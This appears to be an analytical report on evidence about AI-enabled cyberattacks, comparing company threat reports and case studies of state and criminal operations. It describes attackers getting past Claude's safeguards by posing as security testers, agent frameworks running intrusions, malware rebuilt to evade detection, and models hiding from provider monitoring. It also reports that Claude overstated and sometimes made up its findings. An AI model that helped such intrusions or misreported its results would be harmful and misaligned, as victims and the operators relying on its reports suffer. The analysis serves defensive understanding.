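Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users in the study sought help with about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Skill also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic concludes that AI now lets less sophisticated attackers do work that used to require technical knowledge.

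That may be right, but the numbers could have other explanations. The study counts only the techniques for which people used Claude, so an expert who uses 40 techniques and needs help with 20 has a similar count to a beginner who uses 16 and needs help with all of them. The study also dropped accounts with too little detail, which probably removed many beginners who tried one or two things and gave up. That would raise the beginners' average.

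The study also counts each account as one actor. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers now use automated systems to register and rotate accounts. An expert who splits an operation across five accounts will appear in the study as five actors who each use fewer techniques.

The way Anthropic finds accounts could also weaken the correlation. If an account attracts attention when its user is highly skilled or its requests are especially dangerous, unskilled people with fairly harmless requests would be missing from the data. Most of the unskilled people left would be those asking for dangerous things, so skill would seem to matter less among banned accounts than it does among attackers in general. Errors in Claude's grading of skill would also push the correlation towards zero.

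Even a correlation of exactly zero would not establish how much AI adds to users' capabilities, because the rest of the score measures danger. An expert and a beginner might make equally dangerous requests even though only the expert could have done the work without AI.

Verizon, the American telecoms company, drew a calmer conclusion from nearly the same data. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of records for its annual report on data breaches, covering 793 actors according to SOCRadar. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few earlier malware examples. Verizon says AI's main effect is currently "operational", because it automates and scales up methods that defenders already know how to detect (Insurance Journal, 2026).

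Verizon and Anthropic can both be right, because a familiar method may be new to a beginner, who could gain a lot from AI help with it. There is no sign in Verizon's finding that AI was supplying the rare methods an elite team might want, but elite teams are the attackers least likely to appear in the data.

### Four companies, four kinds of record

Threat reports from the big companies differ in what their investigators can see. Google's come closest to covering both the attacker's use of AI and the break-in that follows, because Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on evidence of misuse of Google's Gemini models, its own research into known groups, and the work of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins.

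Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports describe rapid change in how attackers use AI. In November 2025 the group wrote that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. By September 2026, according to CyberInsider, it had found a financially motivated attacker who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. In the title of its November 2026 report, the group wrote that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

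Each edition of a threat report is an update, so it concentrates on what is new. The May 2026 edition from Google Threat Intelligence Group also mentions that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does, though the headlines alone would give a different idea of the typical attacker.

Headlines can also favour one of the rival claims about who gains from AI. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) emphasises the gains of weaker attackers, but according to the article's summary, both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. If both groups scale up, the gap between them would not necessarily shrink.

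OpenAI publishes selected cases from its own accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including scams and propaganda as well as hacking. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines and increasingly using several companies' models, and it repeated the second point in the 2026 edition. Any one company may therefore see only a few steps of an operation, and may underestimate both how much of it AI did and how capable the attacker was.

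The series has since turned to propaganda, the subject of both OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, and its *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October. The absence of hacking cases in these reports does not mean hacking has fallen.

Microsoft relies heavily on security signals from its customers (Microsoft, 2026), so it sees more of what happens to victims than of attackers' conversations with a model. In its March 2026 report, *AI as tradecraft* (title as given by Data Privacy and Security Insider), Microsoft found attackers using AI throughout the attack process. People still controlled the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*.

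Customers' records also give a rough idea of how common each motive is, which the lists of AI cases do not. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for money and 4% were purely for espionage, a ratio of 13 to 1. If criminals and spies used AI in the same share of their attacks, we would still expect far more criminal cases. The ratio is uncertain because good spies avoid discovery.

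Microsoft reported identifying more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 (Zhou, 2025). We can't tell how far those states' reliance on AI grew without knowing how much material Microsoft examined each year and how much content the states produced in total.

### Is sophistication still a clue?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

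This could be true even if AI had helped only a minority of criminals. Suppose 80 of 100 state operations look sophisticated, and so do 20 of 1,000 criminal ones. An investigator who sees a sophisticated operation can be 80% confident that a state is behind it. If AI raises the criminal figure from 20 to 200, that confidence should fall to 29%, because states are behind only 80 of the 280 sophisticated operations. Sophistication is then a much weaker sign of a state, even though four-fifths of criminal operations still look crude.

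The same calculation shows why the claim doesn't settle who gains most. Even if the state had used AI to run three times as many operations, sophistication would still be a poor clue to who was behind an attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. The evidence doesn't go that far, because looking sophisticated to an investigator is easier than staying hidden in a ministry's network for years.

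Anthropic picked these cases for being notable and new, and it says they "aren't typical misuse". They show that some small groups can now run such campaigns, but not how many can. Investigators can still use other clues to identify an operator. For example, Anthropic linked the espionage operator to Russia partly because of its targets.

The September report rightly defines uplift as how much more harm attackers do with AI than without it. Investigators looked for gains in speed, scale and depth, but they observed each attacker only with AI, so they had to estimate from experience how much harm that attacker would have done without it.

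### What one company can see

A company's records can badly misrepresent the mix of attackers who use AI. Suppose 1,000 criminals and 100 state operators use AI. One company's model is used by 60% of the criminals but only 20% of the state operators, because the other state operators have private models or choose another supplier. The company detects 30% of its criminal users and 10% of its state users, who are more careful. Its records would then show 180 criminals and 2 state operators, a ratio of 90 to 1, when the true ratio is 10 to 1.

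| | Criminals | State operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Use this company's model | 600 | 20 | 30 to 1 |
| The company detects | 180 | 2 | 90 to 1 |
| The company describes in a report on ten notable cases | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 |

Criminals are three times as likely as state operators to use the model, and those who use it are three times as likely to be caught, so a true ratio of 10 criminals to 1 state operator becomes 90 to 1 among those caught. The last row shows the effect of an editor who finds state operators more interesting and includes both of those caught in the case reports. A reader would conclude from the company's statistics that states hardly used AI, but from its case reports that they made up a fifth of the misuse.

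Trends in such small numbers mean little. Each state operator in the example has a 2% chance of both using the company's AI and being caught. Even if nothing changed, the company would find no operators about 13% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time, so a jump from two cases to four could easily be luck.

Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can run capable open-weight models offline, where no company can watch them. A state can do the same with a model it has trained itself. When attackers use stolen access, the provider sees their activity under the legitimate customer's name. One attacker in Anthropic's September report deliberately mixed their requests with those of the people whose access keys they had stolen.

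Investigators sometimes infer AI use from what an attacker leaves behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals with a zero-day exploit and concluded with high confidence that an AI model, probably not Gemini, had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. This method can catch users of other companies' models, but it is more likely to catch careless ones, because anyone can delete the comments. It also can't show whether these criminals could have found the flaw without AI.

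Evidence that attackers use AI does not establish that AI caused a rise in attacks. Bengio and colleagues write that incident and threat reports "rarely allow for confident attribution", because a trend may have causes unrelated to AI. For 2024 and 2025, they thought AI had very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. They judged its contribution to data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary, though they thought some attackers would have been unlikely to act without it. That exception matters for low-resource criminals, because AI can help individual criminals a lot without visibly changing the total number of attacks.

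The companies also have products to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces its November findings and promotes its AI defence product on the same page. An AI developer's interests are more mixed, because reports of dangerous misuse advertise how capable its model is and how closely it watches its users, but also invite lawsuits and regulation. I expect these interests to affect the choice of cases and the wording of conclusions more than basic facts such as the number of bans.

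### What the reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse happens. Researchers who studied criminal forums found almost no talk of AI agents running the logistics of cybercrime, but the September reports from Google and Anthropic describe criminals who used agents in real operations. Company records can also establish a minimum count, such as the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, and time stamps can show how quickly an operation moved.

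Outsiders need technical details to check such cases. A commenter on Schneier (2025), *AI as Cyberattacker*, pointed to a complaint that Anthropic's November 2025 report lacked the traces defenders could use to find the attack on their own networks. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes some traces, such as the internet addresses attackers used.

The statistics would be more useful if companies published how many accounts they examined, how many they banned and when they changed their detection methods. If they kept old records, they could also run the same detector over both periods being compared, which would separate a change in attackers' activity from a change in detection. Mishcon de Reya reports that Anthropic now requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, but a company that deletes queries after 30 days can't re-examine them a year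 later.

To estimate how many attackers they miss, companies could have testers imitate beginners and state operators and count how many get caught. In the invented example, if the company caught 30% of the testers imitating beginners and 10% of those imitating state operators, it would estimate that the 180 beginners it detected were part of about 600, and the 2 state operators part of about 20. The estimate for state operators would be very rough, and neither estimate would include people who use other models.

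Two companies could learn more by comparing their lists, since many attackers use several models. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples and seeing how many animals appear in both. If one company finds *n*₁ attackers, another finds *n*₂ and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 180 attackers on one company's list, 100 on the other's and 30 on both, the estimate is 600 attackers in total, of whom the companies have found 250. The method assumes that getting caught by one company doesn't make an attacker more likely to get caught by the other. Careless attackers probably get caught by both, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any elite team that uses only its own model.

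Measuring uplift would also require linking the accounts to victims. If an AI company and an incident-response firm could identify the same ransomware group in their records, they could compare its victims per month before and after it began using AI. They could then compare that change with the change at similar groups that had not yet adopted AI, to account for any overall growth in ransomware. Groups that adopt AI early may differ from the rest, so this would be weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it would measure real attacks against a baseline.

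## Case reports of state-linked operations that automated their work

If states gain from AI mainly by running more operations, case reports should show states attacking more targets or using fewer people, with much the same methods as before. The best-documented case, a Chinese campaign from 2025, mostly fits that pattern. Some later cases fit it less well, and in others nobody has established that a state was involved.

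### Where a state runs short of people

Much of a state's hacking is skilled but repetitive. An intelligence service may want to watch hundreds of ministries, laboratories and defence companies, any of which might expose a vulnerable system for a few days before fixing it. AI agents can check all of them every day, which is more than the service's staff can do.

Adapting known exploits also takes up experts' time. Code that works against one version of a product often fails against another, so someone has to alter it and try again. An agent is well suited to this task because it can quickly tell whether each change worked.

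Stolen data also creates a backlog. If an intelligence service copies 100,000 emails from a foreign ministry, an analyst who spends a minute on each needs about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work. If a model picks out the most promising 2%, the analyst can read those in 33 hours, but nobody will read an important email that the model ranks too low.

Spies need translators to write convincing messages to their targets and to read what they steal. Cybersecurity Dive reports that an Iranian group, which Google calls Calanque Ion, used generative AI to find targets' email addresses, translate material and write lures in local languages. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Russia-based group has experimented with AI in bots that search Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities.

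Deciding which government to spy on and how much diplomatic risk to accept takes far fewer hours than the technical work, but it could become the bottleneck if a senior official must approve every operation.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. Over ten days, it investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

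Each attack began when a person entered a target. The group's software then split the work into tasks for several copies of Claude, which attacked many targets at once and kept separate records for each. The copies studied each target's systems, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they collected. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security companies doing defensive tests.

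Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations: moving from studying a network to attacking it, using stolen credentials to go further inside, and making the final decision on what to take. MSSP Alert's *Google* reports four to six human decision points for each attempted intrusion.

These decisions seem to have taken little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At 10 minutes for each of six decisions, one person could supervise attempts on all 30 targets in 30 hours. The real total was probably higher, because someone also had to build the system and check its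 findings.

The operators had to check much of Claude's work because it often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were publicly available information. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80% to 90% figure is AI's share of the work, which can overstate uplift. If AI had cut the staff hours per operation by that much, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. But agents also do work that people would have skipped, such as examining every service on a network, and this raises AI's share without saving anyone time. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours by hand. With AI, it takes 20 hours of human work, while the agents do tasks that would have taken people 180 hours. AI has then done 90% of the work but saved only 80% of the original hours,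 so the team can run five times as many operations, not ten.

AI seems to have had much more effect on the number of targets and the number of staff needed than on the quality of the attacks. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, and its own programming mostly connected them to Claude. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term work, so the complete operation may have needed many more people than those who supervised the agents.

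Anthropic thinks groups with less experience and money could now attempt attacks on this scale. That seems plausible because the tools were free, so the leading example of state uplift also offers some support to the rival claims about low-resource criminals.

### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic's account lacks the technical traces that critics wanted. It also gives no evidence for attributing the group to the Chinese state and does not explain how Anthropic calculated AI's share of the work. Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, but ordinary scanning software can easily match it, so speed alone is weak evidence of advanced AI.

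Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. This objection was reasonable in 2025, when legitimate users often struggled with refusals and errors. It is weaker now that models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. This progress makes a high degree of automation much more plausible in newer cases, though it can't confirm what happened in September 2025.

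If "a handful" means four or five, the group broke into about 15% of its targets. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations the same people would have broken into by hand in the same time. If they could have attacked only six and broken into four, AI gave them almost nothing, but if they would have broken into only one, it gave them several times as many victims.

### Eight agents in Taiwan's government networks

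On 12 August 2026, the Israeli company Dream published its account of a more automated attack, which took place over about four days in early July. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that up to eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique, in 12 waves. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

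Paganini (2026) reports in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* that the agents also changed tactics when an approach failed. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the operation reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system. Accounts differ on whether the agents broke into all of these or only examined some. Lagonsin (2026) writes in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that they moved into the nuclear agency and the energy companies.

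The evidence for the attack is stronger than the evidence for a state's role in it. Dream recovered the operator's workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, and Tenable reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August. But the ministry did not name a state, and Dream did not name a group, although OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* says the operator used Chinese. Many experts suspect someone based in China, but that person could be a government employee, a contractor or a private hacker.

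AI appears to have reduced the staff the attack needed and perhaps made it faster, without improving its methods. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told TechRadar that the agents had run the intrusion from end to end and "invented nothing new to run it with". Every confirmed way in used familiar weaknesses. A skilled team might also have got in within four days, but it would have needed several people working at once.

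The attacker built the system from two open-source agent platforms. If a state was responsible, the case supports the view that states gain by automating familiar work, but if a lone hacker was, it would be strong evidence that AI lets small actors attack a government.

### Automatic repairs to Russian malware

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a better-resourced espionage operator that it calls GTG-20006. It finds the operator's activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The operator took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

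Unlike GTG-1002, this operator had its own collection of malware. AI agents monitored whether security products detected it. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

Using AI to rebuild detected tools could save an attacker a lot of time. Suppose defenders learn to recognise a tool after 30 days and the attacker needs ten days to rebuild it. The tool is then usable 75% of the time, or 97% if AI cuts the rebuilding to one day. An intelligence service with several spare tools would gain less, since it could switch to another while its programmers rebuilt the first. Anthropic says that capable attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory", so it's unclear how often this worked in practice.

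The operator also used AI to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It stole a drone maker's software and spent several days working out how the drone's vision system was built, who supplied its parts and what an unannounced product would do. Faster analysis can make each theft more valuable and free staff for the next one. A person still made each targeting decision, and Anthropic doesn't say how many people the operation employed before or after it adopted AI.

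### Chinese groups and the search for flaws

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 automated work that normally requires some of the scarcest skills in hacking. Its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations. One automated search for flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group's research continued while its members were away. On a schedule, 13 other agents collected public material, including US military contract notices.

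If most of those flaws were real, AI gave this group much more than extra labour, because a few students could have obtained exploits that smaller states usually have to buy. The group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in one security product, so at least some of the findings do not rest only on a model's unverified reports.

The state connection is uncertain here too. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group's collection of public material matched state intelligence priorities, but names no agency behind it. The members carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence service. One member had been an intern at a Chinese security company, and the group may be better described as contractors or freelancers who supply the state.

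In September 2026, Google described a group with clearer links to espionage. The group had a history of targeting governments and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, had recently built a system to automate break-ins and the work that follows them. The system sent requests to several companies' models, which wrote exploit code and deceptive emails. Mitchell describes the same work as an experiment, and neither account mentions a victim. The accounts show what the group wanted to automate, but not whether the system helped it carry out more operations successfully.

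Other state-linked groups have used AI at many stages of their work without building such a system. Townsend reports that a Chinese group called Basin Castle used language models to profile valuable targets, write malware and solve problems after breaking in. Google also found influence operations using AI. Mitchell reports that it made translation and writing more productive but brought no major advance in what the operations could do.

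### When AI adds little, or replaces missing skills

In 2025, APT28, a hacking group belonging to Russian military intelligence, used malware called LAMEHUG against Ukraine. The malware queried a language model for commands to gather information and copy documents from an infected computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that 2025 was the first year it had found malware that used AI while running.

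CrowdStrike, an American security company, judged LAMEHUG no more effective than earlier malware. APT28's programmers could have written in advance the commands that the AI model generated, so the model saved them little work. Using it also made the malware depend on an outside service that defenders could block. AI can therefore be central to how a state's tool works while adding almost nothing to the state's capability.

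North Korea has gained more from AI through a very different kind of operation, in which it places workers in remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their wages help fund the regime. These workers used to need years of training, but in August 2025 Anthropic reported that people who could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English were using Claude to pass interviews and keep their jobs.

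CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the 12 months to mid-2025, up 220% from the year before. That implies about 100 companies in the earlier year. The rise may partly reflect better detection or a decision to send more workers, so it doesn't measure what AI contributed.

AI mainly reduced the skill these workers needed for each job, so North Korea could use people who had previously been unqualified. This is the same kind of help that beginners get. A state program can therefore benefit from skill-levelling among its own staff, especially if the government has plenty of loyal workers but few good programmers or English speakers. North Korea's hackers use AI too, and Townsend reports that Midnight Neptune, a group that steals cryptocurrency, has increasingly used it throughout its operations.

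### Does automation give attackers away?

Automated attacks can be easier to notice. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's finding that the attackers' tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces even when they succeed. The article doesn't link those hackers to a state, but detection would matter more to a spy than to a thief who needs only a few hours inside a network.

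Automation can be a good choice even when it is noisier. The invented figures below compare a service that works quietly by hand with one that uses faster but noisier agents.

| | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a year | 20 | 100 |
| Share that stay hidden | 50% | 20% |
| Operations that stay hidden | 10 | 20 |
| Operations that defenders discover | 10 | 80 |

In this example, automation doubles the number of hidden operations but produces eight times as many discoveries. It is worthwhile only if each discovery does the service less than one-seventh as much harm as a hidden operation does it good. That may be true when the attacker uses free tools against minor targets, because discovery would do it little harm. It is much less likely when discovery would expose a valuable zero-day or cause a diplomatic crisis. A state could therefore reasonably automate its routine operations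 and leave its most sensitive ones to people.

Automation can also help attackers hide. GTG-20006 used agents to find out when security products had recognised its malware, then replaced the malware. Attackers can also use open-weight models to avoid monitoring by the model's provider, which helped catch GTG-1002. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that suspected members of a China-linked group, UNC6508, ran an open-weight model on computers inside their victims' cloud systems, so the victims paid for the processing power. Victims could still detect the attackers if they were monitoring for unusual computer use.

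### The programs nobody sees

The most capable services may use AI in ways that never appear in a case report. In a campaign that Google traced back to 2023, UNC6508 stayed inside some research networks for more than a year before anyone noticed. Other services may have long-standing access that outside investigators haven't found. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Cybersecurity Dive that defenders can now assume all attackers use AI in some way. If so, a lack of reports about a service is poor evidence that it has not adopted AI.

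The missing cases could also make scale look more important than it is. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of discovering any one operation. They will almost certainly discover at least one if a state uses AI to run 100 operations, but they have only a 23% chance if it uses AI to improve five important ones, and less if AI also makes those five harder to detect. Investigators would then mostly see states that use AI to run more operations, even if just as many states use it to improve a few.

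## Case reports of criminals and lone operators

If AI lets weak attackers do what only stronger ones could before, some people with little skill should by now have completed attacks that used to take a trained team. The public cases show lone attackers achieving far more than one person usually could. But most of them seem to have been capable before they used AI, and for some there is little evidence either way.

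### One person doing a team's work

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) disclosed a series of data extortion attacks by a criminal it calls GTG-2002, who had Claude Code work inside victims' networks instead of only asking it for advice. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the attacks affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The hacker took medical and financial records and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. These demands are a poor guide to what the hacker earned. If these victims paid as often as ransomware victims generally did in 2025 (28%), about five of them paid.

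OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described one sophisticated person doing what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated people. By that description, AI added labour to skill the criminal already had. But Klein also said that Claude carried out the operation from end to end, which makes the criminal's own skill hard to judge, since work a person does without the model is better evidence of what they can do.

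Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the attacker took over hundreds of internal systems and copied 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure probably includes duplicates or people who have died. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that the attacker also copied 15.5 million vehicle registrations, with names and addresses.

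Gambit Security, the Israeli company that investigated the attack, found that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers. If every command took the same effort, and the attacker would otherwise have typed them all, AI let one person do the work of four. CSIS calls the attacker capable and says they directed every stage of the attack. Claude refused to help at first, but the attacker had it working against live targets within 40 minutes. A beginner might have taken much longer or given up.

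Accounts of the case differ on how many organisations were attacked and how many people were behind the attack. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. Live Science describes a small group of attackers, while SC Media and CSIS describe a single hacker. If four people carried out the attack, AI replaced much less labour than the headlines suggest.

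### Attacks run mostly by agents

An extortion operation called JADEPUFFER automated more of its work, and Tenable describes it as the first documented agentic threat actor. It got in through a publicly known flaw in a platform for building AI workflows, then carried out automated database extortion. When one step failed, its agent identified the cause and sent a corrected version within 31 seconds.

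An agent that repairs its own mistakes could make up for an operator's serious lack of skill. Tenable's profile describes the operation's methods but not what the operator knew, so it doesn't establish whether the agent did so here.

Tenable also compared JADEPUFFER with the operator who attacked Taiwan's government and with a third person, apparently based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. The three had no known connection, yet their capabilities looked very similar. Tenable attributes this to the free AI tools available to all of them, and calls the agents' contribution "additive, not transformative" because the rest of the methods were ordinary. The similarity would be good evidence that AI narrows skill gaps if one of the three were a beginner and another an expert, but nobody has shown that their skill levels differed in this way.

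The Zhuhai operator was probably not a beginner. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found the operator's tools and logs because a configuration mistake had left them open to the internet. The operator had agents scanning for vulnerable systems, but the confirmed successes came from manual work, which yielded data from three targets and control of 11 other systems. Tenable treats the case as a sign that the barrier to entry is collapsing, but the case is weak evidence for this because the operator could already break into systems by hand.

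### A zero-day and some broken ransomware

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group linked a zero-day exploit to AI. The criminals behind it weren't beginners. Google calls them "prominent", and they were planning together to exploit the flaw against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers. The attacker also needed a valid password, which is a modest obstacle for criminals who can buy stolen ones. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the plan before anyone used the exploit.

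AI may have helped this group find a previously unknown software flaw, which criminals would usually have to buy or do without. The program's logic contradicted itself, because an exception undermined a check that the program was supposed to enforce. Google thinks the best language models are good at finding such contradictions, which ordinary scanning tools tend to miss. Finding them would help a capable group attack targets that had fixed every known flaw, as we would expect if the claim about mid-tier actors is right.

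Less skilled criminals have had more trouble. CSIS reports that the ransomware group FunkSec acknowledged using AI to write some of its code. The ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord share encryption flaws that come from templates produced by WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

Faulty encryption can ruin an extortion attempt. Victims who can recover the files themselves don't need to pay for a key. If nobody can recover the files, paying achieves nothing, and other victims may find out. An attacker who can't read the code may not notice either fault, because the files look scrambled in both cases. Victims lose files that nobody can recover, even if the attacker makes no money.

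These failures are weaker evidence of how beginners would do with agents. WormGPT's users had to find the errors in its code themselves, whereas JADEPUFFER's agent found and corrected an error on its own. An agent can still miss a flaw that doesn't cause an obvious failure, and bad encryption may be such a flaw.

### Artex and similar frameworks

In the second half of 2026, many more people got access to agents that can run an attack. Artex is software that directs AI agents through the steps of an intrusion. Its developer published it free on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it within weeks. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the user supplies a target and an objective, then one agent divides the work into tasks and others carry them out with little further input.

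Google had already reported in May that a suspected Chinese group was using two similar frameworks against a Japanese technology company. By 30 October the problem had become common enough that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave victims guidance on dealing with "machine-speed intrusions".

The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Researchers first saw 7,596 of them (90%) after the withdrawal, so withdrawing the original didn't stop the spread. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than criminals.

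Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that both criminals and states use Artex. Cisco Talos finds that the users are largely financially motivated criminals and attackers linked to China. The FBI alert, part of which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints, describes two notable campaigns. In one, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts, a figure that measures the attackers' reach rather than the damage. Greig reports that Microsoft blames Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

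Amazon's investigators found groups that used Artex to steal credentials for AI models, then used the stolen access to search for more credentials. The investigators concluded that small groups can now run several intrusion campaigns at once on a scale they previously couldn't manage. This is good evidence that AI helps groups short of staff, but weaker evidence that it helps beginners, because a small group may be highly skilled.

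The attack on the European Commission is harder to classify. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack four weeks later. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor a motive. The news outlet Politico reported that the EU's own cybersecurity service had identified the link to Artex. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack using an AI tool.

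The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's decision to take several services offline as a precaution. Investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission had also disclosed breaches in January and March, before Artex existed, so attackers could get into its networks without the framework. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so the case can't show whether Artex let a weak attacker succeed.

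### More harm from familiar methods

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a sudden increase in AI-assisted attacks, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold in a network. As recently as 22 September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

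AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in the total number of attacks. For example, criminals could make 100 attacks every month while the number using AI rises from 10 to 50. The NCSC also finds the frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so investigators will recognise AI more readily in attacks that use them than in an attack by a careful hacker who consulted a chatbot.

None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The NCSC adds that the agents use tools a typical attacker could already get. But it says the frameworks still increase capability, because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

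An AI agent can improve an attacker's chance of finding a flaw without any new technique, by checking every system. If a company has 200 systems on the internet and one has an old, forgotten flaw, an attacker with time to check ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. An agent that runs the same checks on all 200 will find it every time, provided the checks can detect it, so the chance rises 20-fold.

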